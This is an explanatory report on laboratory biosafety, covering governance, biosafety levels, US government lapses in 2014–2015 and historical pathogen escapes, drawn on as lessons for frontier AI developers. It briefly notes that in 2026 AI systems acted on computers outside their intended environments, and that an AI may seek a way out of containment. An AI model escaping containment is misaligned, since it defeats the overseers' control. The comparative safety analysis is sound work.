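# Safety culture in biology and chemistry research laboratories, and what it can teach AI developers

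## How are hazardous research laboratories run, and why compare AI developers with them?

Laboratory safety is the practice of keeping dangerous research materials from harming the people who work with them and the public. In biology, the main danger is infection with the bacteria and viruses under study, and preventing it is called biosafety. In chemistry, the dangers are mostly fire, explosion and poisoning. Universities, companies and government agencies run laboratories with these hazards. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, also call themselves labs, and some have adopted rules and vocabulary from biosafety. Whether they chose well depends partly on how biology and chemistry laboratories work.

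### The research group and the people who watch over it

The research group is the basic unit of academic science. A principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, leads the group, chooses its research questions, raises its money and is formally responsible for its safety. The US rules on dangerous pathogens, in the Code of Federal Regulations, define the PI as the one person who directs a project and is responsible to the institution for its scientific and technical direction.

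In practice the PI has a lot of freedom. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of academic chemistry by a US scientific advisory body, compared the PI to a small business owner. Both are responsible for every function of the enterprise, and neither answers directly to a boss about safety. University presidents and deans are more like the town's mayor, who relies on inspections, fines and the occasional closure rather than telling shopkeepers how to run their shops.

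PIs are also often away from the bench, writing grant applications, managing the grants they win and dealing with paperwork. In a 2007 survey that the National Research Council cited, faculty spent an average of 42 percent of their time meeting administrative requirements, and a repeat in 2012 found much the same. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) therefore run the laboratory day to day, often without the training or authority to do so. In some groups the PI does not know how to carry out the newer procedures.

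Most of these people are trainees, many of them in their first research job, and they move on after a few years. Some departments also rotate first-year students through usually three groups, for three weeks to three months each, so a laboratory may have to train several newcomers who will soon leave. Trainees depend on the PI's good opinion, and the council's committee found that this can keep them from raising questions about safety. They may also come to see safety work as taking time away from their dissertations.

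Universities employ environment, health and safety (EHS) staff to inspect laboratories, train people and advise on hazards. Most injuries on a campus happen in kitchens, residences and maintenance work, so safety offices developed under the facilities or finance department, and many still report there rather than to whoever oversees research. People on campus also disagree about what EHS staff are for. University managers expect them to monitor every risk on the site, some professors regard them as stand-ins for government inspectors, and others want help with compliance. No safety office can have an expert on every experiment, and researchers lose respect for staff who cannot answer their technical questions. Students who hear about safety only from EHS staff may conclude that it is the job of EHS.

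Environmental health and safety staff usually have no authority over the principal investigator who runs a laboratory. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, recalled a graduate course about the job that taught the difference between who could shut a laboratory in theory and who could do it in practice. The class learned that tenured professors often got more leniency than other staff.

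The other internal check is the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews proposed experiments before they start. US institutions that take federal research money must have one if they work with engineered genetic material (recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA). But Gillum pointed out that a project on unmodified Ebola virus, avian influenza or coronavirus would not require the committee's review. The committee also depends on what applicants tell it. Members of one that Gillum managed learned only by asking that a researcher had left part of a plague project off the registration forms.

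### Biosafety levels, guidance and law

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level requires certain working practices, safety equipment and building design, and adds to the requirements of the level below it.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Biosafety and Biosafety Levels* gives a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* as an example for biosafety level 1 (BSL-1). Staff work with it on an open bench, wear gloves and coats as needed, and wash their hands at a sink. *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, belongs at BSL-2. At this level, staff restrict entry during work and use a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker, for any step that might splash or throw droplets into the air. They sterilise waste, typically with pressurised steam in an autoclave.

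BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff handle the microbe only inside a cabinet, and doctors monitor their health. The building also helps contain the microbe. Fans draw air from the clean areas towards the contaminated ones and never recirculate it, and people enter through two sets of self-closing, locking doors. BSL-4 is for microbes, such as Ebola virus, that cause often fatal infections and for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. Workers change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. They handle the virus in a gas-tight cabinet or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the pressure inside the suit is high enough that air flows outward if the suit tears. The laboratory occupies its own building or a sealed-off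 zone, with its own air supply and exhaust. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories are both called high-containment laboratories.

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use barriers in series, so if a cabinet leaks, the airflow in the room should still hold the microbe inside. People have to keep these barriers working, and some of that work is mundane. At the University of New Hampshire, which had a BSL-3 laboratory for anthrax and plague, Gillum had to work out which motors needed emergency power to keep air flowing inward during an outage. Gillum also changed the batteries in the electronic door locks, because the university's IT staff did not want to go through the background checks required to enter.

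Lab Manager, a trade magazine, stressed in September 2026 that a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and that the same organism may call for different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. The standard US manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, takes the same approach. The CDC publishes it with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the first edition came out in 1984. The BMBL's foreword calls it "not intended to be a regulatory document", while conceding that some people use it as one. It is written as guidance because no single manual can cover every combination of hazard and precaution. The editors want each laboratory to assess the risks of its own protocols.

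Binding law applies to a much shorter list, the select agents. These are pathogens and toxins that the US government regards as a potentially severe threat to human, animal or plant health, or to animal or plant products. They include anthrax bacteria, smallpox virus, foot-and-mouth virus and the poison ricin. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, the current rules implement an act that Congress passed in 2002. The year before, someone had posted letters containing anthrax spores to targets in the United States. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*. Each certificate covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The institution must also name a Responsible Official, whom the government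 vets.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, enforces these rules. Institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release to the program, which can suspend or revoke their registration. At the end of 2024 it oversaw 230 institutions and 8,902 people with approved access. Of these institutions, 181 had approval to work at BSL-3 or the equivalent level for animal research, and only eight had approval to work at BSL-4.

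One benefit of the law was that universities found out which dangerous pathogens and toxins they had. No central inventory existed when the rules arrived in 2002, so biosafety officers had to ask researchers to look through their freezers. Gillum recalled that the search at New Hampshire turned up the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularemia, along with several toxins. But many researchers destroyed their samples and gave up the work rather than comply with the rules.

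Every registered institution must write a biosafety plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the plan's procedures must be sufficient to contain the agent, and the institution "should consider" the guidance in the BMBL when writing the plan. Even for the most dangerous organisms, then, the law requires containment but leaves much of the method to the laboratory.

Outside the select agent list there is even less compulsion, and American biologists mostly govern themselves. Rose Hadshar surveyed biological safety standards in 2023 for the research firm Arb Research and concluded that most of those in the United States are voluntary, with the select agent programme as the exception. Gillum counted five main US systems for governing biological research, two of which carried penalties: the select agent rules and a workplace standard on blood-borne pathogens. The other three were conditions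 on federal funding, and institutions that broke them did not always lose the money.

### Safety culture, near misses and the difference between research and operations

Because laboratories largely govern themselves, safety depends on what people do when no inspector is in the room. Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards in those conditions. The National Research Council described three overlapping periods in thinking about accidents. Engineers first looked for technical fixes. They then came to see that a worker's mistake often stems from a decision someone higher up made long before. The third period focused on culture, and the term "safety culture" is usually traced to the investigation of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

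Specialists have never agreed on a single definition of safety culture, and the concept can be vague. A scale makes it more useful. Parker and colleagues, whose work the council summarised, distinguished five types of organisation. At the bottom, people care only about not getting caught. In the middle, they have systems for every hazard and believe that this is enough. At the top, safety is part of how they do any job. A laboratory in the middle could pass every inspection, which is why the council's committee worried that training built around regulations would produce little more than compliance.

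Safety culture is hard to observe, and serious accidents are too rare to measure it by. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are much more common. The difference is often a fraction of a second or an inch. All the conditions for an accident were present, so people can learn from a near miss without anyone being hurt, provided that someone reports it. US aviation has had a system for reporting near misses since 1976. Pilots and other personnel send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator normally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA had received more than a million reports by the time of the National Research Council's study, including over 70,000 in 2012. The study's committee thought chemists could build something similar, though a useful report would have to specify the chemicals involved and the experience of the people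 handling them.

Safety researchers often use aviation and the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, as models. Both are operations, meaning work that repeats a known process. An airline flies the same types of aircraft along the same routes thousands of times. A refinery's engineers can write down each step, work out how it might fail, train people to follow the procedure and then inspect for drift from expected performance. Exploratory research, by contrast, is work whose steps and results are not known beforehand. A chemist who makes a compound for the first time may not know how much heat the reaction will give off, and has no expected performance to check it against.

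Some laboratory work is largely routine, such as growing a familiar bacterium in a BSL-3 laboratory, and unexpected things happen at refineries too. Still, research plans change often, even in the most tightly regulated area of biology, where the law requires scientists to describe their work in advance. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to registrations that required its review. Of these, 551 altered a project's stated objectives or the documents attached to them, and another 126 added new objectives. Together, these 677 changes amount to almost three per registered institution that year.

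Industrial research laboratories show that open-ended work and systematic safety can coexist. According to the National Research Council, many adapt the rules for chemical plants to bench work by having the people who will run a process help analyse its hazards and revisit the analysis when they expect the process to change. Unlike universities, these laboratories also have a chain of command in which managers are accountable for safety.

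### Why AI developers invite the comparison

Developing a frontier AI system is more like exploratory research than like flying an airliner. Developers do not know in detail what a new model can do until they test it, and they do not fully understand the hazards they are testing for. Senior researchers have high standing inside and outside their companies. They also compete with rival companies, much as academic scientists compete for publications and grants.

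People in both fields talk about containment. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), grades of safeguards for AI models, after biosafety levels. In 2026 the AI industry also had containment failures, in which systems being tested or used internally acted on computers outside their intended environments.

The comparison applies to the training, testing and internal use of new AI systems, which resemble laboratory work. Serving a finished model to customers daily is closer to operations, and aviation may well be the better guide there.

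AI developers differ from biology laboratories in some obvious ways. An AI system working on a task may find a way out of its containment, whereas a virus does not search for one. A careless biologist is likely to be the first person infected, so biologists have a reason for caution that AI researchers lack. AI developers may have one advantage over universities, because they are companies and their managers can give senior scientists orders in a way that a dean seldom can.

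Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how well research laboratories have controlled their hazards, including where they failed and what led them to improve. The second is how much of that experience applies to organisations whose hazard is a computer program.

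## How did US government laboratories mishandle anthrax, influenza and smallpox in 2014 and 2015?

Within a year, four serious lapses came to light in US government laboratories. The CDC sent anthrax extracts that might still have contained live bacteria to rooms not equipped for live anthrax. It also shipped a dangerous flu virus to another laboratory in a sample labelled as a milder one. A scientist found smallpox in a cold room near Washington, and the Army learned that it had been shipping live anthrax for a decade. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

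The CDC helps write the standard American biosafety manual and enforce the select agent rules, so these failures did not come from a lack of expertise. Official investigations documented them unusually well, so readers can follow each failure step by step, but four cases cannot show how often laboratories fail.

Two of the cases involve inactivation, which means treating a pathogen so that it can no longer infect. Scientists do this routinely so that they can handle the pathogen at a lower biosafety level. The danger is that a sample with some live pathogen left in it looks the same as a fully inactivated one.

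### Anthrax at the CDC

The CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta supports about 150 laboratories that would test suspicious samples after an attack. In 2014 its staff wanted to try a faster way to identify bacterial species from their proteins, using a mass spectrometer. They hoped to use the first results in a funding proposal, according to the CDC's own investigation of the incident (CDC, 2014). The staff planned to kill the bacteria at BSL-3, check that they were dead and carry the extracts to BSL-2 laboratories for analysis.

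On June 2 the laboratory's supervisor asked for help from another CDC group that had done the same thing with *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. That group soaked the bacteria in formic acid for ten minutes and added a solvent. It then spread a little of the mixture on a plate of nutrient jelly and treated the extract as sterile if nothing grew in 48 hours.

This worked for *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are dormant cells that survive chemicals lethal to ordinary bacteria. Scientists can remove spores by passing the extract through a very fine filter. At least two published papers on similar work with anthrax called for this step, and one of them had found that the formic acid method did not sterilise anthrax. The CDC's investigators concluded that neither the supervisor nor the scientist who did the work knew this literature well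 enough.

The scientist was fairly new and had never used this procedure on dangerous pathogens. On June 5 the scientist prepared extracts of eight select agents, including anthrax. The supervisor had asked for virulent strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, although the manufacturer states that the instrument cannot tell strains of the same species apart. The laboratory always filtered anthrax DNA before it left BSL-3, but the scientist assumed that these protein extracts did not need filtering because the borrowed instructions did not include that step.

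A colleague then asked whether filtering would affect the readings. To find out, the scientist filtered half of each extract, and the two spread samples from both halves on 16 plates. The *Brucella* group had recommended 48 hours of incubation, but after a phone call, the scientist believed 24 hours was enough.

Nothing had grown on the plates after 24 hours. The scientist moved the extracts to a BSL-2 room next door and, over the following week, took portions to two other laboratories. The scientist also meant to sterilise the plates in the autoclave and throw them away, but had trouble opening the door and put them back in the incubator. On June 13 the colleague took them out for disposal and saw anthrax growing on the plate from the unfiltered extract. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the problem if the autoclave door had opened a week earlier.

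The laboratory had shortened the incubation, but the investigators were not sure that waiting 48 hours would have helped, because the treatment had damaged the surviving spores and chemicals carried over onto the plate could have slowed their growth. The laboratory lacked a test that had been shown to work for anthrax.

The extracts that left BSL-3 had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the plated samples had spent only ten minutes. In later experiments, the 24-hour treatment killed all the ordinary anthrax cells and all but four of 50,000 spores. The CDC therefore judged it extremely unlikely that anyone had come into contact with live anthrax.

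Staff reported the growth at once, but for the first week nobody was clearly in charge of the response. The CDC struggled to work out who had been near the extracts, partly because employees often followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards. Some people who worked nearby learned of the incident only when they saw laboratories being closed. The first public figure for staff who might have been exposed was about 75, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Frieden later told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 people and had then concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed.

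The investigators' main criticism was that the laboratory had no written study plan approved by senior scientists. Someone who knew anthrax could have read such a plan and spotted the missing filter, the unnecessary use of a virulent strain and the unproven sterility test.

The same laboratory had made a very similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It then added checks and required the principal investigator to sign off on shipments, but only for DNA, so the new rules did not cover the protein extracts of 2014. Frieden admitted that the CDC had corrected individual incidents without dealing effectively with the broader pattern.

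### H5N1 in a sample of milder flu

When the anthrax incident happened, the CDC's leaders did not know that another of the agency's laboratories had already made a mistake. In January 2014 a CDC influenza team received a sample of H9N2, a bird flu that usually causes mild disease in poultry. It also received two strains of H5N1, which is far deadlier to poultry and can make people severely ill. The team wanted to grow the viruses in cells and compare them with existing candidate vaccines.

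The scientist who did the work on January 17 later described adding the H9N2 to its cells, disinfecting the safety cabinet, and only then handling the H5N1. Those steps would have taken at least 90 minutes. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the scientist last opened the virus freezer at 10:54 and signed out at 11:45. That left 51 minutes for the work, a compulsory shower and a change of clothes.

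The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. There were no notes of the procedure, and after almost six months the scientist could not remember the details, so the investigators never established exactly how H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture. The whole division was short of time before the World Health Organization's (WHO's) next meeting on flu vaccines, in February. It typically supplies between half and three-quarters of the data for these meetings.

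Before sending a virus out, the team confirmed that the intended strain was present but did not routinely test for others, so the contaminated H9N2 culture passed. On March 12 the CDC shipped some of it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory that wanted to test a poultry vaccine. Chickens there died in a way that H9N2 could not explain. The researchers found H5N1 in the sample and told the leader of the CDC team on May 23.

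The team confirmed the finding that day, but the CDC's senior leaders did not hear about it for more than six weeks. According to CDC, the team leader was first concerned that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources. The team leader later decided that no report was needed, because both laboratories had handled the virus at the right containment level and so nothing had been released. The federal guidance was ambiguous on this point, because it instructed laboratories to report a release but did not state that an unauthorised transfer counted as one.

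Meanwhile, a second CDC team kept using the contaminated virus because nobody had warned it. On June 23 its leader asked whether a laboratory error might explain some odd results, and the first team's leader finally told the branch chief. The division director heard on July 2 and met everyone involved on July 8, and the division officially reported the incident the next day. CIDRAP News' *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* recounted that Frieden had known for only 48 hours when he described the incident to reporters.

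The branch's quality management system held more than 500 documents, but none was an approved procedure for that laboratory on handling several flu viruses in one day. Two teams had separate instructions for adding virus to cells, and only one set called for negative controls, which are cultures without added virus that can reveal contamination. The CDC found no sign that anyone had been exposed, since everyone who handled the mixture had worked under enhanced BSL-3 conditions.

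### Smallpox in a shared cold room

The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one at the CDC and one in Russia, are supposed to hold the virus. On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist found more of the virus in a cardboard box while clearing out a cold room before a move. The cold room was in a building the FDA had long occupied on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland.

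Twelve boxes at the back of the room held 327 glass vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. The labels suggested that the vials were made between about 1946 and 1964 (FDA, 2016). The building dates from 1968, so the vials must have come from somewhere else. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty then. Several investigations failed to establish who had owned the vials or how they got there.

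The FDA missed at least two good opportunities to find the smallpox vials. It did not search all its laboratories when countries gathered their smallpox stocks after eradication, or when the select agent rules came into force. Those rules prompted freezer searches at universities, but such searches work only if someone is responsible for each freezer. Several FDA laboratories shared this cold room, and a panel set up by the NIH found that neither agency had made any one person responsible for the space and its contents. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quoted that finding.

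The discovery did not go smoothly either. The scientist found the vials at about 12:30 and told a division director, and the two looked through more boxes. They left the boxes in the cold room and went to find the director's supervisor, who was out until late afternoon. At about 5:30 the supervisor called the NIH official responsible for select agents, who told her to bring the material over. She helped tape the boxes into a larger box and carried it by hand to another building. The FBI and the CDC learned of the vials at around 6:30, six hours after the discovery.

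The FDA investigators criticised both the delay and the packaging. Kenneth Bernard, the retired public health official who chaired the NIH panel, agreed in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus* that the packaging was improper but considered the response appropriate overall. The FDA told reporters that the vials labelled as infectious were still sealed and intact (Los Angeles Times, *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says*, 2014).

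Laboratories once kept smallpox as a matter of routine. The vials became a serious hazard as conditions outside the laboratory changed, and nobody was keeping track of them. The FDA has since made one named person responsible for each place where it stores hazardous biological material. Scientists who leave must transfer their samples to someone else or destroy them. The agency also searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing dangerous.

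### Live anthrax from Dugway

The largest of the four failures happened at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Dugway produced dead anthrax spores for laboratories developing detectors and medical tests. Dead spores are useful because they keep the outer shell that the detectors and tests respond to.

Staff exposed each batch of spores to gamma radiation and then tried to grow bacteria from a small portion. If nothing grew, they issued what they called a death certificate. They certified 86 batches this way between 2004 and 2015, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). On May 22, 2015, a private company competing to supply new detectors reported live anthrax in its sample. Hassell, a senior Defense Department official, told Congress that the company had decided to test the sample before using it (*Opening Statement*, 2015).

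Dugway still had material from 33 of its batches, and 17 of these contained live spores. Samples from the 17 had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, in some cases because the original recipients had passed them on. Congress's audit agency, GAO, put the number of shipments at 575. The samples contained few live spores and were liquid, so the risk to laboratory workers was low. Thirty-one people began precautionary treatment.

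Dugway's first problem was the radiation dose. Laboratories set the dose using kill curves, which show how many spores survive a given dose. In *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of a July 2015 hearing, Hassell confirmed that all four Defense Department laboratories that inactivated anthrax had worked outside the range of their experimental data. The chairman, Tim Murphy, compared this to microwaving a dozen cups of coffee for the time needed to heat one.

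The test for surviving spores should have caught any batch that received too little radiation, and the Pentagon's reviewers saw the failure of this test, rather than of the radiation, as the key problem. Dugway tested only 5 percent of each sample, the smallest share of the four laboratories, as CIDRAP News' *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported from the Pentagon's review. If ten live spores are scattered at random through a sample, testing 5 percent of it will miss all ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). Dugway also ran the test very soon after irradiation, and damaged spores can take longer than usual to start growing.

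The U.S. Army investigators argued that the rules required the impossible. A laboratory had to register if it held even one live spore, but not if all its spores were dead. Proving that a sample contains no live spores requires testing all of it, which uses it up. The investigators also could not rule out that some spores had repaired themselves after tests found none alive. These scientific difficulties are real and may explain some of the failures.

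Dugway ignored warnings that its irradiation did not reliably kill anthrax. Batch after batch had shown growth after irradiation, and staff had routinely irradiated those batches again. Daniel Sosin of the CDC told members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Dugway should have taken this as a sign that its method had too little margin of safety. Another dose solved the problem for each batch that failed, but the failures should also have raised doubts about the batches that had passed.

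Dugway had an even clearer warning in 2007, when a customer found live anthrax in a shipment that Dugway had certified as dead. Greg Demske, a lawyer for the inspector general of the US health department, testified at the same hearing that Dugway had ignored its own test, which had shown live bacteria. The inspector general can fine laboratories, but a fine on the Army would only have moved money within the government. Dugway got a letter telling it to review its practices.

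Inspectors did not find the problem either. They visited every two or three years, usually with notice, and checked written procedures and the building's condition. They did not review the production protocols.

### What changed at the CDC

The CDC closed the bioterrorism laboratory in June 2014 and the influenza laboratory soon afterwards. On July 11 it stopped all transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories, then lifted the ban for each laboratory once it had made corrections. The incidents strengthened critics of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and that October the White House paused federal funding for some of these experiments.

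The CDC responded to the anthrax incident most directly by creating a review board. According to CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015), the board must approve every protocol for inactivating material and moving it from a high-containment laboratory to one with a lower containment level. The June 2014 experiment had no such outside check. The CDC also introduced an electronic inventory of specimens, a way to report concerns anonymously and a course on risk assessment, which 161 people had taken by October 2015. In September 2015 it gave one senior scientist, Steve Monroe, permanent responsibility for laboratory safety across the agency.

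The CDC had also asked outside biosafety experts and scientists to examine its laboratories. They found, in CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), that leaders' commitment to safety had been "inconsistent and insufficient at multiple levels" and that many employees saw safety as separate from the agency's real mission. Staff who worked in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories gave the most negative answers in the advisers' survey.

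The agency had no consistent way to assess the risk of an experiment before it began, and sometimes did not assess it at all. Its biosafety committee reviewed only work with engineered DNA, so it would not have reviewed the anthrax experiment. Many scientists thought the safety office focused mainly on compliance and knew too little about laboratories. Some divisions had little or no contact with the office.

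A significant share of staff also feared that reporting an accident would get them or the CDC into trouble. In the flu case, the advisers noticed that scientists at every stage had worried about breaking the select agent rules, but none mentioned worrying about biosafety. The advisers wanted the CDC to punish people only for failing to report. But in July 2014 the agency had promised "appropriate personnel action" against those who had contributed to the anthrax incident or could have prevented it. Some scientists who believed they had always worked safely told the advisers that the punishment had affected them too.

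The CDC responded that the advisers had done most of their work in August and September 2014, before many of the changes. CIDRAP News' *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety* reports that one of the panel's chairs confirmed the dates. The CDC's point is fair regarding the reforms, but it has less force against the findings on culture, since a new board does not by itself stop employees from fearing the consequences of reporting.

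New rules did not end the mistakes. The White House had ordered federal laboratories to hold a safety stand-down, a temporary halt to work. Months later, as Murphy reminded the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, the CDC disclosed a transfer of Ebola from a BSL-4 to a BSL-2 laboratory. Marcia Crosse of the GAO testified that by July 2015 the CDC had adopted an agency-wide policy on transporting specimens, but not the other agency-wide policies its internal working group had recommended. Government Executive (2016) reported that outside experts who later reviewed the CDC's progress praised the decision to put a scientist in charge of safety but found that morale had suffered.

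### Were these cases of human error?

No inspection or planned safety check found any of the four problems. The CDC found the live anthrax because of a stuck door, and the H5N1 because chickens died in another agency's laboratory. The smallpox turned up during a move. A cautious customer exposed the failures at Dugway, as another customer had in 2007. Each problem could easily have gone unnoticed for longer, and there may have been others that nobody found.

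Three of the laboratories also read too much into a reassuring test, which gave people the confidence to send the material out. Anthrax that showed no growth after 24 hours could still be alive, and a sample that tested positive for H9N2 could also contain H5N1. At Dugway, finding no live spores in a 5 percent sample was weak evidence that the other 95 percent had none.

People made mistakes in all four cases, but careful people working under the same arrangements would mostly not have avoided the harm. Human error is therefore not the main explanation, although the CDC's advisers called it the fundamental cause of incidents like the CDC's.

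A careful scientist could have followed the *Brucella* instructions exactly, including the full 48-hour wait, and still sent out live anthrax. Even a conscientious user of the FDA's cold room had no duty to open other people's boxes. At Dugway, the protocols themselves were at fault. The Pentagon's first review found that staff appeared to have followed them correctly, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015).

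The Army's later investigation placed much more blame on individuals. Investigators found that Dugway's managers had allowed "a culture of complacency" since at least 2008 and had played down accidents or blamed outsiders. They also found that some staff had manipulated the records used to certify anthrax as dead. They recommended that the Army consider holding twelve people accountable, including two former commanders. But they could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because the science behind the method was so weak.

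Human error explains the flu incident better than it explains the others. A scientist rushed a procedure that needed more time, and a team leader did not report the result. If either had acted differently, the incident would have been smaller or might not have happened. But the advisers also argued that organisations need several layers of checks because people make mistakes. A test for H5N1 before the March shipment could have caught this mistake, no matter who had made it.

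## What happened when pathogens escaped into the community?

The American lapses of 2014 and 2015 are not known to have made anyone ill. Pathogens from other laboratories and plants have infected people or animals outside, in what are called containment escapes. Investigators have reconstructed several of these escapes well enough to identify the barrier that failed, or probably failed. These cases are not a fair sample of all escapes. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), so the escapes that become known tend to be the ones that caused visible illness.

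### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on August 11, 1978. One of her doctors mistook her rash for a reaction to medication, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until August 24. She died on September 11, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught smallpox and recovered, and more than 300 people went into quarantine.

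The world's last natural case of smallpox had been in Somalia ten months earlier, so suspicion immediately fell on the smallpox laboratory on the floor below Parker's studio. Its head, Henry Bedson, was a respected virologist whose research supported the WHO's eradication campaign. He died on September 6 of self-inflicted wounds. Tests could not distinguish the virus that infected Parker from a strain that Bedson's staff had handled on July 24 and 25.

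The laboratory's equipment was mostly adequate for containing the virus, but its working practices were not. The rules confined the virus to one small room, where staff were supposed to do all open work inside a safety cabinet. The official inquiry, Shooter (1980), *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, found that the cabinet worked well but that staff did not always use it. It was too cramped for some of the work, so they drew fluid off infected cultures on the open bench, sometimes 90 dishes in a session. They also went to the outer room mid-procedure to use its centrifuge, incubators and freezer, still wearing the same gowns and gloves. Each time they opened the door, air could flow out with them.

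These habits had developed as the research changed. Bedson took over the department in 1975 and rarely supervised the laboratory after that. A doctoral student who did much of the work told the inquiry that Bedson had never watched her handle live smallpox virus. The WHO was reducing the number of smallpox laboratories, and Bedson had agreed to stop smallpox work by the end of 1978. In May of that year he took in 22 more strains, and the pace of work rose, perhaps tenfold. Nobody reconsidered the precautions when the laboratory began to grow much more virus.

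Several outside bodies had a chance to notice the problems. An inspector for the government's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group spent half a day at the laboratory in 1976, saw no smallpox work in progress and accepted Bedson's assurances. The group, of which Bedson was a member, recommended approval even though the laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room. The approval required him to report significant changes in staff or work, but he did not. WHO inspectors had "considerable reservations" after a visit in May 1978, but the WHO let the work run to its planned end and told neither the health ministry nor the university. The university's own committee on pathogens, which Bedson chaired, had not met since February 1977.

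Vaccination was the last line of defence. After smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the university decided that year to offer the vaccine to everyone in the medical school, but the policy lapsed. Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966.

How the virus reached Parker is still unknown. Shooter thought it most probably travelled through the air. A service duct with badly fitting panels connected the outer laboratory room to a room upstairs where she telephoned suppliers several times a day, and on July 25 she placed an unusually large number of orders. When investigators released tracer particles in the laboratory, some reached the telephone room. However, the committee knew of no proven case in which smallpox had spread through the air from laboratory cultures. It also considered that a colleague who visited both the outer laboratory and Parker's studio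 could have carried the virus on hands or clothes. The committee doubted that either route could have delivered a large dose without an unnoticed accident.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, and witnesses vigorously disputed the committee's account in court. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the dismissal to mean it was in no way at fault. But the dismissal does not explain why the strains matched, and with no smallpox left in the wild, it is hard to see where else the virus could have come from.

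There had also been a warning in 1966, when an earlier photographer in the same studio was probably the first case in an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox that infected 73 people. The laboratory had been growing that form of the virus at the time. Shooter considered the laboratory the likely source but could not prove it twelve years later. The university had held no formal inquiry in 1966.

### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003 and 2004

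Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people before the WHO declared it under control in July 2003. Within a year, researchers had caught it in laboratories in three cities.

The first was a 27-year-old in Singapore who was studying West Nile virus. On August 23, 2003, he worked with a frozen West Nile sample that later tested positive for SARS virus as well. The laboratory had specialised in diseases such as dengue, according to the National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003), and had agreed during the epidemic to grow live SARS virus for other researchers. *SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher* reported the review panel's finding that safety procedures there varied widely from one worker to the next. The laboratory failed to keep two viruses separate, as the CDC's flu laboratory also did a decade later. WHO's *SARS case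 in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) recorded no further transmission.

In December 2003 a scientist at a military research institute in Taipei caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory after he opened a sealed transfer chamber to clean up waste that had leaked inside it. He flew to a conference in Singapore before he felt ill, but he infected nobody. The case shows that a laboratory's high biosafety level gives little protection once a worker opens the barrier.

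The Beijing escape was the only one of the three that spread. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in March and April 2004. Neither was known to have worked with live virus, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). One was a 26-year-old whose mother came to care for her. The mother died and a nurse fell ill, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. In all, China reported nine cases, and Beijing isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people.

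A joint Chinese and WHO investigation found that the most plausible source was supposedly inactivated virus, which staff had brought into a general laboratory without adequately testing that it was dead. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reported that the timing fitted the infections, but that the WHO could not fully exclude other explanations. If the finding is right, laboratory staff in Beijing made the same mistake that the CDC and Dugway later made with anthrax, though only the Beijing mistake led to a death.

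### Foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, 2007

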